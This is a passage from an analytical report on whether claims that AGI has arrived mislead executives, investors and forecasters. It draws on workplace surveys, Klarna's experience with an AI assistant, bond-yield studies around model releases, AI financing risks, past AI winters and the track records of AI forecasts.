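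Yotzov and colleagues trust the forecasts partly because the same panels have predicted their own sales and employment a year ahead quite accurately. That record is less reassuring about AI, because these executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average and 28% of them didn't use it at all. The 60% who expect no effect on productivity by about the end of 2028 may well be underestimating AI, the opposite of the mistake that worries Ng. In early 2025, British executives forecast a 0.8% fall in employment, and less than a year later they had already revised that to a 1.4% fall.

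Some executives may also overrate what AI has already done. In *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues report on a survey of more than 700 finance executives, who said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. The gain was much smaller when Baslandze and colleagues calculated it from the changes in revenue and staffing that the same executives attributed to AI. They suggest that better work may take time to bring in revenue, but the executives could also have been reporting an impression. The executives expected AI to have almost no effect on total employment in 2026, though those at large companies expected a 0.8% cut.

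### Cuts made in anticipation

A Return on AI Institute survey of 1,006 senior executives best fits Ng's complaint. According to the institute's announcement in HRTech Cube's *Study*, only 2% said their organisation had made large job cuts because of AI it was actually using. Nearly 90% had already reduced or frozen hiring because of productivity gains they expected later. The institute's cofounders, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, also wrote in Harvard Business Review in January 2026 about layoffs based on AI's potential.

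The 2% covers only large job cuts, while the 90% includes any slowdown in hiring, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. The 90% is also very hard to reconcile with the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, whose respondents overwhelmingly reported no effect on employment. A recent hiring freeze might not show up in staff numbers yet, and the institute's respondents mostly worked for organisations that already got value from AI, but the gap is too wide for both surveys to describe a typical firm. The institute concludes that companies should train their staff and leaders, and it is a partner of Scaled Agile, which sells training.

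Acting in anticipation of AI can also be sensible. A company that leaves ten posts empty for a year avoids hiring people it would soon dismiss if the AI works, and it can still fill the posts if the AI does not. A hiring freeze also does not imply a belief in AGI, since better customer-service software would be reason enough.

Executives often cut staff for more ordinary reasons than AI. In a Chief Executive magazine survey summarised by Allwork.Space, 59% of companies that shed workers in 2025 cited falling revenue. Cost-cutting programmes came next, and AI was third. S&P Global found that 83% of the roughly 1,200 large companies in one of its share indices had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. Yet among large enterprises in its survey, the share reporting job losses from AI exceeded the share reporting job gains by only eight percentage points.

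Executives also have a motive to attribute job cuts to AI, because "we are investing in AI" sounds much better to shareholders than "our sales are falling". Fortune (2025) treats some of the best-known cuts (48,000 jobs at UPS, 14,000 at Amazon and 15,000 at Verizon) as early evidence of companies using AI to restructure, but outsiders can't tell how many of those jobs would have been cut anyway.

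*'AI Won't Take Your Job' and Other Things CEOs Say* (Zepeda, 2026) describes a Gartner survey of 350 executives at billion-dollar companies that already used AI agents or other automation. Eighty per cent had reduced their workforce, but the companies that cut most had nearly the same financial returns as those that cut least. This doesn't prove that the cuts were useless, since companies that cut deeply may have been doing worse to begin with.

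### The 95% failure rate

Many commentators support the view that executives expect too much by quoting a figure of 95% for the share of corporate AI projects that fail. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which Aditya Challapally and three coauthors at MIT's Project NANDA published in July 2025. The abstract, which appears in the University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace*, gives 95% as the share of organisations with no return, then contrasts them with the 5% of pilots that earn millions. The failure rate for organisations can differ from the failure rate for pilots. If 100 companies each ran 20 pilots and each had one success, 95% of the pilots would have failed, but every company would have had a successful pilot.

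The sample was also small. According to PPC Land, the NANDA team reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. Five per cent of 52 organisations is two or three. Taipei Times (2025) described the research as a survey of 300 projects in which the executives in charge reported zero return on 95%. That description merges separate parts of the research.

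The figure also measures only how formal AI investments affect profit and loss (Fortune, 2025). The same research found that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. If an accountant uses a private account to finish a report an hour early, the figure doesn't count that hour as a return on the employer's AI project.

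Other surveys give very different success rates, largely because they define success differently. The IBM figures below come from a survey of 2,000 chief executives, which Ivanova (2025) describes in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*.

| Survey | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MIT's Project NANDA | A measurable effect on profit and loss | 5% of organisations |
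| McKinsey | At least 5% of operating profit, and "significant" value | 6% of respondents |
| IBM | Use across the whole company | 16% of projects |
| IBM | The promised return on investment | 25% of projects |
| McKinsey | Any contribution to operating profit | 37% of respondents |
| Return on AI Institute | Any value at all | 90% of organisations |

IBM's 25% is the most relevant to Ng's claim because it is the share of projects that delivered what somebody had promised. Three in four fell short, so either executives or the people selling to them were too optimistic. But a low success rate doesn't show that the projects as a whole were a mistake. If a company spends $50,000 on each of 20 pilots and only one succeeds, its failure rate is 95%. If that one pilot saves $2 million a year, the company still saves twice its total spending in the first year.

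In IBM's survey, 64% of the chief executives also said the risk of falling behind made them invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. This supports Ng's view that executives choose projects on weak grounds, but they could fear falling behind competitors without believing that AGI was close.

McDonald's is an example of a disappointing AI project that had nothing to do with AGI, because the company was betting that a product could do one narrow job. Ivanova reports that McDonald's spent three years trying an AI system for taking drive-through orders before giving up. The system once tried to add bacon to an ice cream and gave another customer an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets.

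### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later lender, is the best-documented case of a company that committed early to AI, and both sides of the argument can cite it. In February 2024 it launched a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Klarna soon claimed that the assistant did the work of 700 people and had cut the average time to resolve a query from 11 minutes to two.

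A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that "AI can already do all of the jobs that we, as humans, do". His claim goes at least as far as most human-level definitions of AGI, though he didn't use the term. In May 2025 he said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, resulting in "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) quotes him that September as saying, "We probably over indexed a little bit on that".

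The reversal was much smaller than many headlines implied. When Klarna announced it, the new scheme had two freelance agents, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing most employees who left. By September, Klarna was advertising just over two dozen jobs.

Siemiatkowski's belief about AI does not explain the cuts very well either. Klarna had already gone more than a year without hiring when he made his remark to Bloomberg. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, blamed an excessive focus on containing costs and suspected that Klarna wanted to look efficient before going public (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). Siemiatkowski's own explanation also emphasised cost.

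Klarna's accounts show how much it saved. The yearly figures below come from Fintech Takes, and the half-yearly ones from Klarna's *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026).

| Period | Spending on customer service and operations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million |
| 2023 | $240 million |
| 2024 | $203 million |
| First half of 2025 | $102 million |
| First half of 2026 | $112 million |

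Spending fell by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, and by $37 million in the year of its launch. In the filing for its share sale, Klarna credited the assistant with saving $39 million in 2024, according to The Information. The accounts don't show whether the earlier savings had run out and the assistant produced all the new ones, or whether spending would have kept falling without it.

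Klarna's more recent figures are fairly good. Spending on customer service rose by about 10% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while revenue rose by 35%, or 27% without gains from selling loans to investors. The company had cut its workforce by half since 2022, mostly by not replacing people who left, as Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* explains. By early 2026 its revenue per employee was nearly $1.4 million, four times the 2022 level (Klarna, 2026).

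City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* attributes the company's return to profit partly to cost-cutting, but notes that the shares had lost nearly 70% of their value since the sale. The profit is weak evidence about AI. Klarna made $27 million before tax in the second quarter of 2026, but this included $69 million from selling loans, and it had no such gain a year earlier.

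The modest part of Klarna's bet on its AI assistant paid off. The software writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him on to a person. Such a tool can save a lot of money if most customers ask simple questions, but it is far from AI that can do every human job. Klarna got into trouble when it relied on the assistant for harder questions too. Brynjolfsson and coauthors, whose results Yotzov and colleagues mention, found that generative AI made human support agents at a large software company much more productive.

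### Forrester's "competent AGI"

None of these companies is known to have changed a plan because somebody announced AGI. In September 2026, however, the research and advisory firm Forrester told its clients to do roughly that. It had published a definition in August 2025, under which AGI is software that can "autonomously act in pursuit of goals across domains" by doing three things:

- learning new skills
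- collaborating with people and machines
- building software tools

Forrester preferred this to a comparison with human intelligence because managers can observe whether software does these things. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages, called competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. At the competent stage, the software works within one field under close supervision. It carries out connected tasks over several days and detects gaps in its knowledge but can't reliably fill them.

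After Huang's post, Forrester judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the competent stage. Astra did best on tool-building because it had written its own software libraries during ARC-AGI-3 without being asked. It could learn within a session but needed OpenAI's harness to retain anything afterwards. It was weak at collaboration because it was unreliable at asking questions to clarify a goal and could not negotiate trade-offs or adapt to a colleague's preferences over months. Forrester announced that AGI had arrived, although it thought Astra had barely passed two of the three criteria.

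This conclusion doesn't follow from Forrester's own definition, which requires software to act autonomously and across domains, while the competent stage requires only supervised work in one domain. Forrester's *Demystifying Artificial General Intelligence* sets an even higher bar, describing AGI as highly autonomous systems that can outperform humans at a wide range of economically valuable tasks. Astra matched the professional on only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

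Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria 13 months in advance and explaining how it scored Astra, which Huang did not do. But it wrote that the competent stage had come a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible, although it had itself forecast 2026 to 2030.

Forrester advised clients to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model", and said this should change what their next planning meeting was about. Astra can do the same things under either name. Managers can already decide what to use it for if they know that it writes its own tools, forgets what it learned last week and needs close supervision. Hearing only "AGI" may lead them to assume that it can learn a job over several months as a new employee would, which is one of the abilities Forrester found missing.

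The best argument for the label "AGI" is that it gets attention. Many executives barely use AI and could easily ignore another model release that should have made them reconsider their plans. If the label gets them to look at the list of capabilities, it may do some good, especially at complacent companies.

Forrester sells this kind of advice, as well as events, which gives it a reason to prefer a dramatic name. Its post ends by inviting clients to book a session. Similarly, *The IT Singularity Is Here* announced that an "IT singularity" had "already arrived" and advertised a series of events about it.

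The post suggests that clients should ask their teams what they would do differently if "independent AGI" arrived next year. A team could plan more easily if asked about a specific ability, such as AI filling the gaps in its own knowledge without help.

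## Market prices and investment data

Investors can act on an AGI claim within minutes. Ng fears that exaggerated claims will draw too much money into AI, and that the disappointment afterwards will leave the field short of funding. Market prices provide little evidence that the word "AGI" affects investment. But companies are spending very large sums on data centres, and lenders could lose a lot of money whatever companies call their models.

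### Share prices after Huang's declarations

American markets first reacted to Huang's September post on Tuesday 8 September 2026, after a public holiday. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2% that day. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15%, and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank rose 2%. Nvidia had fallen 0.3% after Huang's podcast claim in March.

Other news could explain the price moves, so they can't support Roytburg's inference that investors either don't believe Huang or had already allowed for AGI in the price. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra the previous Thursday, and Gil Luria told Roytburg that this gave OpenAI the leading model for the first time in about a year. CoreWeave and SoftBank both depend heavily on OpenAI, so a better model was reason enough to buy their shares. Luria also thinks traders sell Nvidia shares to buy companies such as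 CoreWeave, in which case good news for AI could lower Nvidia's share price.

The March claim is a slightly better test because Huang made it on a podcast, not in reply to news of a model launch. But shares often move 0.3% for no identifiable reason. Huang has made three AGI claims by Fortune's count. If each such claim added 0.5% to a share price that typically moves 2% a day for other reasons, a researcher would need about 125 of them to detect the effect reliably.

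Even if there were more claims to study, share prices would be a poor guide to what investors think about AGI. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that they are "a giant pain in the butt" because they reflect so many things. The two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are still private, and competition between them could keep profits low even if the technology is superb.

AGI could also lower share prices by raising interest rates, because higher rates make future profits worth less today. For example, if a share will pay $5 next year and its payments will grow 3% a year forever, an investor who requires a return of 8% would pay $100 for it. If AGI raised the growth rate to 5% but the required return to 11%, the share would be worth about $83.

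### The interest-rate test

Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting expected inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that these should rise sharply if investors expect AI to transform the economy. The reasoning has four steps:

1. People prefer fairly steady living standards to being poor now and rich later.
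2. If they expect AI to make them much richer, an extra dollar will be worth less to them in the future than it is today.
3. They therefore save less, or borrow against their future income.
4. With fewer savings to go round, borrowers have to offer higher real interest rates.

The simplest version of this is an old formula in economics:

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person. *ρ* (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future just because it is later. *θ* (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Chow and colleagues write *θ* as 1/*σ*, where *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. Economists usually put *σ* between 0.2 and 2, which puts *θ* between 0.5 and 5.

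Fear of extinction would raise interest rates too, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. In the formula, this fear increases *ρ*, and a 5% annual risk of extinction would add about five percentage points to the rate. High real rates could therefore reflect either optimism about AGI or fear of extinction.

The table shows what happens if expected growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, with *ρ* at 1%, the value Chow and colleagues use as an illustration.

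| *θ* | Real rate with 2% growth | Real rate with 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 6% |
| 1 | 3% | 11% |
| 2 | 5% | 21% |

The ten-year real rate on US government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). If *θ* is 1, this fits expected growth of about 1.9% a year, which would be very ordinary. In a survey Halperin helped run, most groups, from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to growth. That would raise real rates by only about the same amount.

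Investors could still think explosive growth is possible. A ten-year rate reflects the whole decade, so if everyone expected 10% growth to begin in five years, the rate should be about 7%, not 11%. If they saw only a 10% chance of such growth starting now, the rate should rise by about 0.6 points, which is hard to distinguish from other movements in rates. A 50% chance should add about 3.2 points. The test is therefore good at detecting widespread confidence in an AI boom but can easily miss a belief that the chance of one is low but still serious.

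When Chow and colleagues first published the argument online in 2023, real interest rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, holders of long-term bonds could lose heavily. A bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment in ten years would lose about 53% of its value if real rates jumped from 2.91% to 11%. An investor who dismissed AGI because no system had cleared a very high bar could overlook this risk.

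The test also doesn't measure belief in AGI under most definitions. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that causes either economic growth above 30% a year or human extinction. They mention a definition based on performing every cognitive task, but say the difference hardly matters because such AI would plausibly speed up growth enormously. But slow construction, regulation or a shortage of electricity could hold growth back for years. An investor could therefore agree with Huang that AGI has arrived and still be willing to lend to the US government at 2.91%.

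### Objections to the test

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues discuss a related problem. If AI mainly invents new things worth buying, such as a drug that adds ten healthy years, an extra dollar may be as valuable to rich people in 2040 as it is today. People would then have no reason to save less. The same is true if people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', because nobody feels richer when everyone's spending grows equally.

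Uncertainty also lowers real rates, since people save more when they might end up poor. In the standard formula, this effect is small for the whole economy. With *θ* at 1, annual growth would need a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points to cancel the eight-point rise in the table. But an individual worker faces far more uncertainty than the whole economy, because AI could double national income and still put that worker out of a job.

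In Caleb Maresca's model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who rely on wages expect to lose out, so they still want safe bonds even though the economy is booming. The extra return on shares over safe assets grows from 6% to more than 20%.

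This is the most serious objection because it reverses the prediction using assumptions many people already find plausible. Chow and colleagues' supporting evidence includes data on inflation-linked bonds and surveys from 89 countries, in which higher expected growth went with higher real rates. But none of it comes from an economy in which machines were replacing most workers, so it can't show what would happen in the case Maresca describes.

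### Treasury yields around model releases

Another approach is to watch how bond prices change when investors learn something new about AI. A bond's yield, the annual return a buyer gets, falls when its price rises. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) apply this approach to Treasuries, the US government's bonds. The July 2026 version uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model.

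Andrews and Farboodi compared yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it. On average, some long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point and stayed lower for about six weeks. More than half the releases were in 2025, so the periods overlap. To account for this, they used a regression that divides each day's change among all the releases near it.

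To test whether chance could explain the falls, the researchers picked random trading days from the same years as fake release dates, and repeated this 5,000 times. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, ten-year yields fell more for real releases than for almost all the fake ones. That result held after a correction for testing many bonds, but the result for the full 30 days did not. There is thus good evidence that yields fall around releases, but weaker evidence that the fall lasts.

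Andrews and Farboodi then used the forecasting site Metaculus to sort the releases into good and bad news about AI progress. Forecasters there predict when a single system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general skill with robots and do well on several knowledge tests. Their median date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved closer. The simple formula predicts the opposite, since faster AI progress should mean more growth and higher rates.

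If *θ* is 2, the standard model, taken literally, implies that each release cut expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to nearly 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. The model also allows for the possibility that investors came to see extinction or unlimited plenty as less likely. Halperin told Roytburg that the falls suggest investors were disappointed on average. But it would be strange for them to be disappointed mainly by the releases that made forecasters more optimistic.

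Economists have proposed several ways in which good news about AI could lower yields:

- **Inequality.** In Maresca's model, the savers who buy safe bonds expect to lose from AI even as the economy grows.
- **Saving by the rich.** Ricardo Caballero argues that an AI boom enriches people who save much of what they gain, and their extra savings push rates down.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth brings in more tax, so the US government becomes better able to repay its debts.

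The first two fit badly with what American households have been doing. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more* (2026) finds no sign that people are saving more out of fear of AI, and the saving rate is close to its historical low. The S&P 500 share index rose 80% between ChatGPT's launch and late July 2026, and this wealth is probably leading people to spend more. A national average could still hide a small group of very rich savers.

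*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) argues that AI could lower Treasury yields because faster growth would make government debt safer. It uses official budget estimates that productivity growth 0.1 percentage points slower over a decade would reduce government revenue by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. By its calculation, 0.1 points of extra growth would lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully priced it in. The ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points in the 15 days around an average AI release. To explain that fall, each release would have to add only about a hundredth of a point to expected growth, which is much more plausible than a large loss of growth.

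However, if investors had come to see US debt as safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the same releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price. This explanation also doesn't account for the finding in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

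Whether a release counts as good or bad news also depends on how AGI is defined. Around the 13 "bad" releases, forecasters on another Metaculus question became slightly more confident on average that human-level AI would exist before 2040. The same release could therefore push back the forecast date for a system with robotic skills while raising the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040. Andrews and Farboodi suggest this may be why yields did not rise after the "bad" releases.

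The study covers new models, not AGI claims, and ends before Huang and Brockman made theirs, but it is still useful for judging the share-price moves. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear effect on Nvidia or the S&P 500 around the same releases. If Nvidia's shares showed no reliable pattern across 30 release dates, there is little reason to expect one after Huang's posts.

### Why real interest rates have risen

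Real interest rates have risen three to four percentage points since 2021, according to Roytburg. Someone who applied the formula uncritically might conclude that investors had started to believe in an AI boom.

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested this idea. They estimated the long-run real interest rate, excluding temporary ups and downs. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They then added up its changes over the three days around each major AI release. The rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over those days, so AI news does not explain the rise. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of it. But three-day windows would miss investors who changed their minds gradually, after months of using AI at work.

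Heavy corporate borrowing to build AI data centres could also raise real interest rates, even if nobody expects 10% growth. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that real borrowing costs in major economies reached their highest level in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. Halperin also attributes some of the rise to spending by the largest cloud companies.

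The economist Robin Brooks blames the US budget deficit, rather than AI investment, for pushing up long-term yields. In August, he argued in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) that data on national saving and investment pointed overwhelmingly to the deficit. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) used the sharp fall in AI shares in early November as a natural experiment. The shares fell because investors feared tighter rules for data centres, but long-term yields hardly moved, which Brooks took as evidence that AI had not been pushing them up. *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt* (Ma, 2026) brought the argument to a wider audience.

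One week is a short test, because companies may not change their borrowing plans within days of a fall in share prices, and other news can easily hide a small effect. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026), the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on 16 November. That rise is almost three times the size of the fall that Andrews and Farboodi consider large.

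### How much companies are spending and borrowing

The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, cite forecasts that this would roughly double in 2026. They say the five firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match the spending. Roytburg puts the big cloud companies' capital spending at around 2% of GDP a year.

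On their reading, spending on this scale makes sense only if there is a real prospect of a productivity boom. Bond prices seem to conflict with that view, but the two can be reconciled because bond prices depend on savers all over the world, while a handful of executives control the spending. An executive may also build data centres to avoid losing customers to a rival, without a firm view on economic growth.

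The 2025 spending came before Huang and Brockman declared AGI, so their declarations cannot have caused it. Earlier promises of AGI might have, since OpenAI and others had named AGI as their goal for years. The clearest sign that the term "AGI" has affected an investment is the reported AGI milestone in Amazon's deal with OpenAI, but payment would depend on the companies' own definition, not the public's.

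Companies are increasingly paying for the expansion with debt. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. This is more than twice the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that these companies may have to pay just over $4 trillion in total, including bonds, leases, guarantees, purchase commitments and backup loans.

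In November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Nvidia, for example, invests in OpenAI, which pays other companies for computing power, and those companies buy chips from Nvidia. If OpenAI's customers spend less than it hoped, Nvidia loses on both its investment and its chip sales. The Bank warned that such connections make trouble in one place more likely to spread, though it found that recent market shocks had spread only a little and that AI investment had supported global growth.

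The dangers the Bank describes come from how companies borrow, so an honest definition of AGI would not make a data centre's loans easier to repay.

### Whether revenue supports the spending

There is a good case that companies are building data centres to meet customer demand. Nvidia had revenue of $96 billion in the quarter it reported in late August 2026, up 106% in a year, and expected $108 billion in the next. Marketing alone could not explain sales that large. But Nvidia's revenue is largely other companies' AI spending, and it doesn't show whether those companies will earn the money back.

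Suppose the five firms spend $380 billion in 2025 and $760 billion in 2026, the equipment lasts five years, and investors want a 10% return. The firms would then need to earn roughly $300 billion a year from the equipment after paying for electricity and staff. This overstates what AI must earn, since some of the money goes on ordinary cloud computing and on buildings that last for decades. But it covers only two years of spending, and the firms will have to replace chips as they wear out or become obsolete.

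$300 billion a year is only about 1% of America's GDP, and AI could be worth that much without meeting a human-level definition of AGI. A company will pay for software that handles simple customer queries or writes most of its code, even if the software can't learn a new job in a week. Rapid improvement on the Remote Labor Index suggests that the range of AI work worth paying for is growing quickly.

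The survey evidence is less encouraging, since only 37% of McKinsey's respondents credited AI with any operating profit. Many businesses may therefore be spending money on AI that has not yet raised their profits. If they cut that spending, the data centres could lose money even while the models kept improving.

### The AI winters

Ng bases his fear of a funding collapse on history. Inflated hopes contributed to both of AI's famous "winters", but neither started because someone lowered the bar for human-level AI.

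In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that it had nowhere produced the major impact its researchers had promised. One of his main criticisms was that methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities grew too quickly. If a chess player has 30 options at each turn, looking five moves ahead means considering about 24 million sequences. The Council cut its support, and serious AI research continued at only a few British universities.

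Early promises about AI were extravagant. In 1965 the American AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Few people have set a higher bar for AI. Simon was wrong about how soon machines would clear it, and a stricter definition would not have corrected his timing. The American cuts to AI funding in the 1970s also had a cause unrelated to hype. From 1969, Congress required military research to have a direct military purpose, which made open-ended AI projects harder to fund.

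The second AI winter followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation reportedly saved tens of millions of dollars a year by using one to work out which parts each customer's order needed. Other companies rushed to build their own. Many found that the rules were expensive to keep up to date and that the programs failed badly on cases nobody had foreseen. They lost interest in the late 1980s, and the American military also cut its AI budget.

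This episode is better evidence for Ng's general warning. AI researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned in 1984 that excessive enthusiasm would end in an AI winter, and one came within a few years. The word "expert" may have led some buyers to expect more judgment than the programs had. But sellers presented expert systems as tools for one specialised job, not as general intelligence, so a clear and modest definition did not prevent the bust.

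Ordinary workstations also undercut the makers of Lisp machines, which were specialised computers for running AI programs. Around 1987, workstations became good enough to run the same software for much less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Today's lenders face a similar risk with AI chips. A cheaper chip, or a model that needs far less computing power, could leave a data centre's owner unable to repay its debts even if AI fulfilled all its makers' promises.

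## Forecast records under looser and stricter definitions

Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast is easy to mark wrong because he said what machines would do and by when. Testing the last step in Ng's argument, that people lose out because they expected too much of AI, requires forecasts that are as definite, and many now exist. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's test results and AI companies' revenue, while business leaders have often predicted too early that machines would replace workers.

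### Forecasts that were too high

Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that he expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year, reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five.

The forecast about developers falls due in January 2027, and by early December it looked almost certain to fail. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude "led" just over 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Despite this rapid growth, the share was only about a quarter of the work at one of the companies best placed to automate it.

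Amodei's forecast about research has done far better. Patel also mentions that OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million reward. Mathematics is only one field, but the forecast has until January 2028 to come true.

Amodei had also predicted that AI would write 90% of code. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, this became a claim about code at Anthropic after the deadline passed. The scorecard also lists Elon Musk's forecast of AGI by the end of 2026. Musk is already right if Huang's September post was correct, but almost certainly wrong if AGI has to match a well-educated adult at everything. Anyone scoring his forecast must first choose a definition, already knowing which one would make him right.

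*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* cites two failed predictions as reasons to doubt forecasts of human-level AI. Hinton warned that AI would replace radiologists, and many executives and engineers expected driverless cars to be widespread long before now. The driverless-car forecast was wrong mainly about what AI could do, since the cars kept meeting situations their makers had not prepared them for. That was not the main problem with Hinton's forecast, because AI did learn to read many scans well but did not replace radiologists.

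The best-known detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, has so far been slightly too fast. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario in 2025, estimates in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that real progress has run at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures are included. At 75%, a development the scenario set two years ahead would take two years and eight months. The scenario had China's government bringing the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. It also had public interest in AI growing much faster than it has in the survey used for the grading.

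The group is grading its own work, and one of the graders, Eli Lifland, had expected superhuman coding about two years later than the model behind the scenario predicted. Even so, a reader who took the scenario's dates literally would have anticipated 2026 better than one who dismissed it as hype.

### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were subject experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to outcomes that AI later achieved.

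| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' probability scores 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, both much worse than always answering 50%. However, the four mistakes are not independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results.

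The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and carbon-capture plants to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all 38 questions, the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the current trend. Participants' accuracy was also almost unrelated to their views on long-term dangers such as human extinction, so it is little help in deciding whose warnings to believe.

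The institute's newer panel has made similar mistakes. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that AI would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. The miss was less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

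The panel's forecast about the Millennium Prize problems is a better example because the achievement is beyond dispute. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the problems by 2040, and AI did so about a year later. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, but hardly anyone who expected it so soon would have put the chance at only 60%. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from solving these problems.

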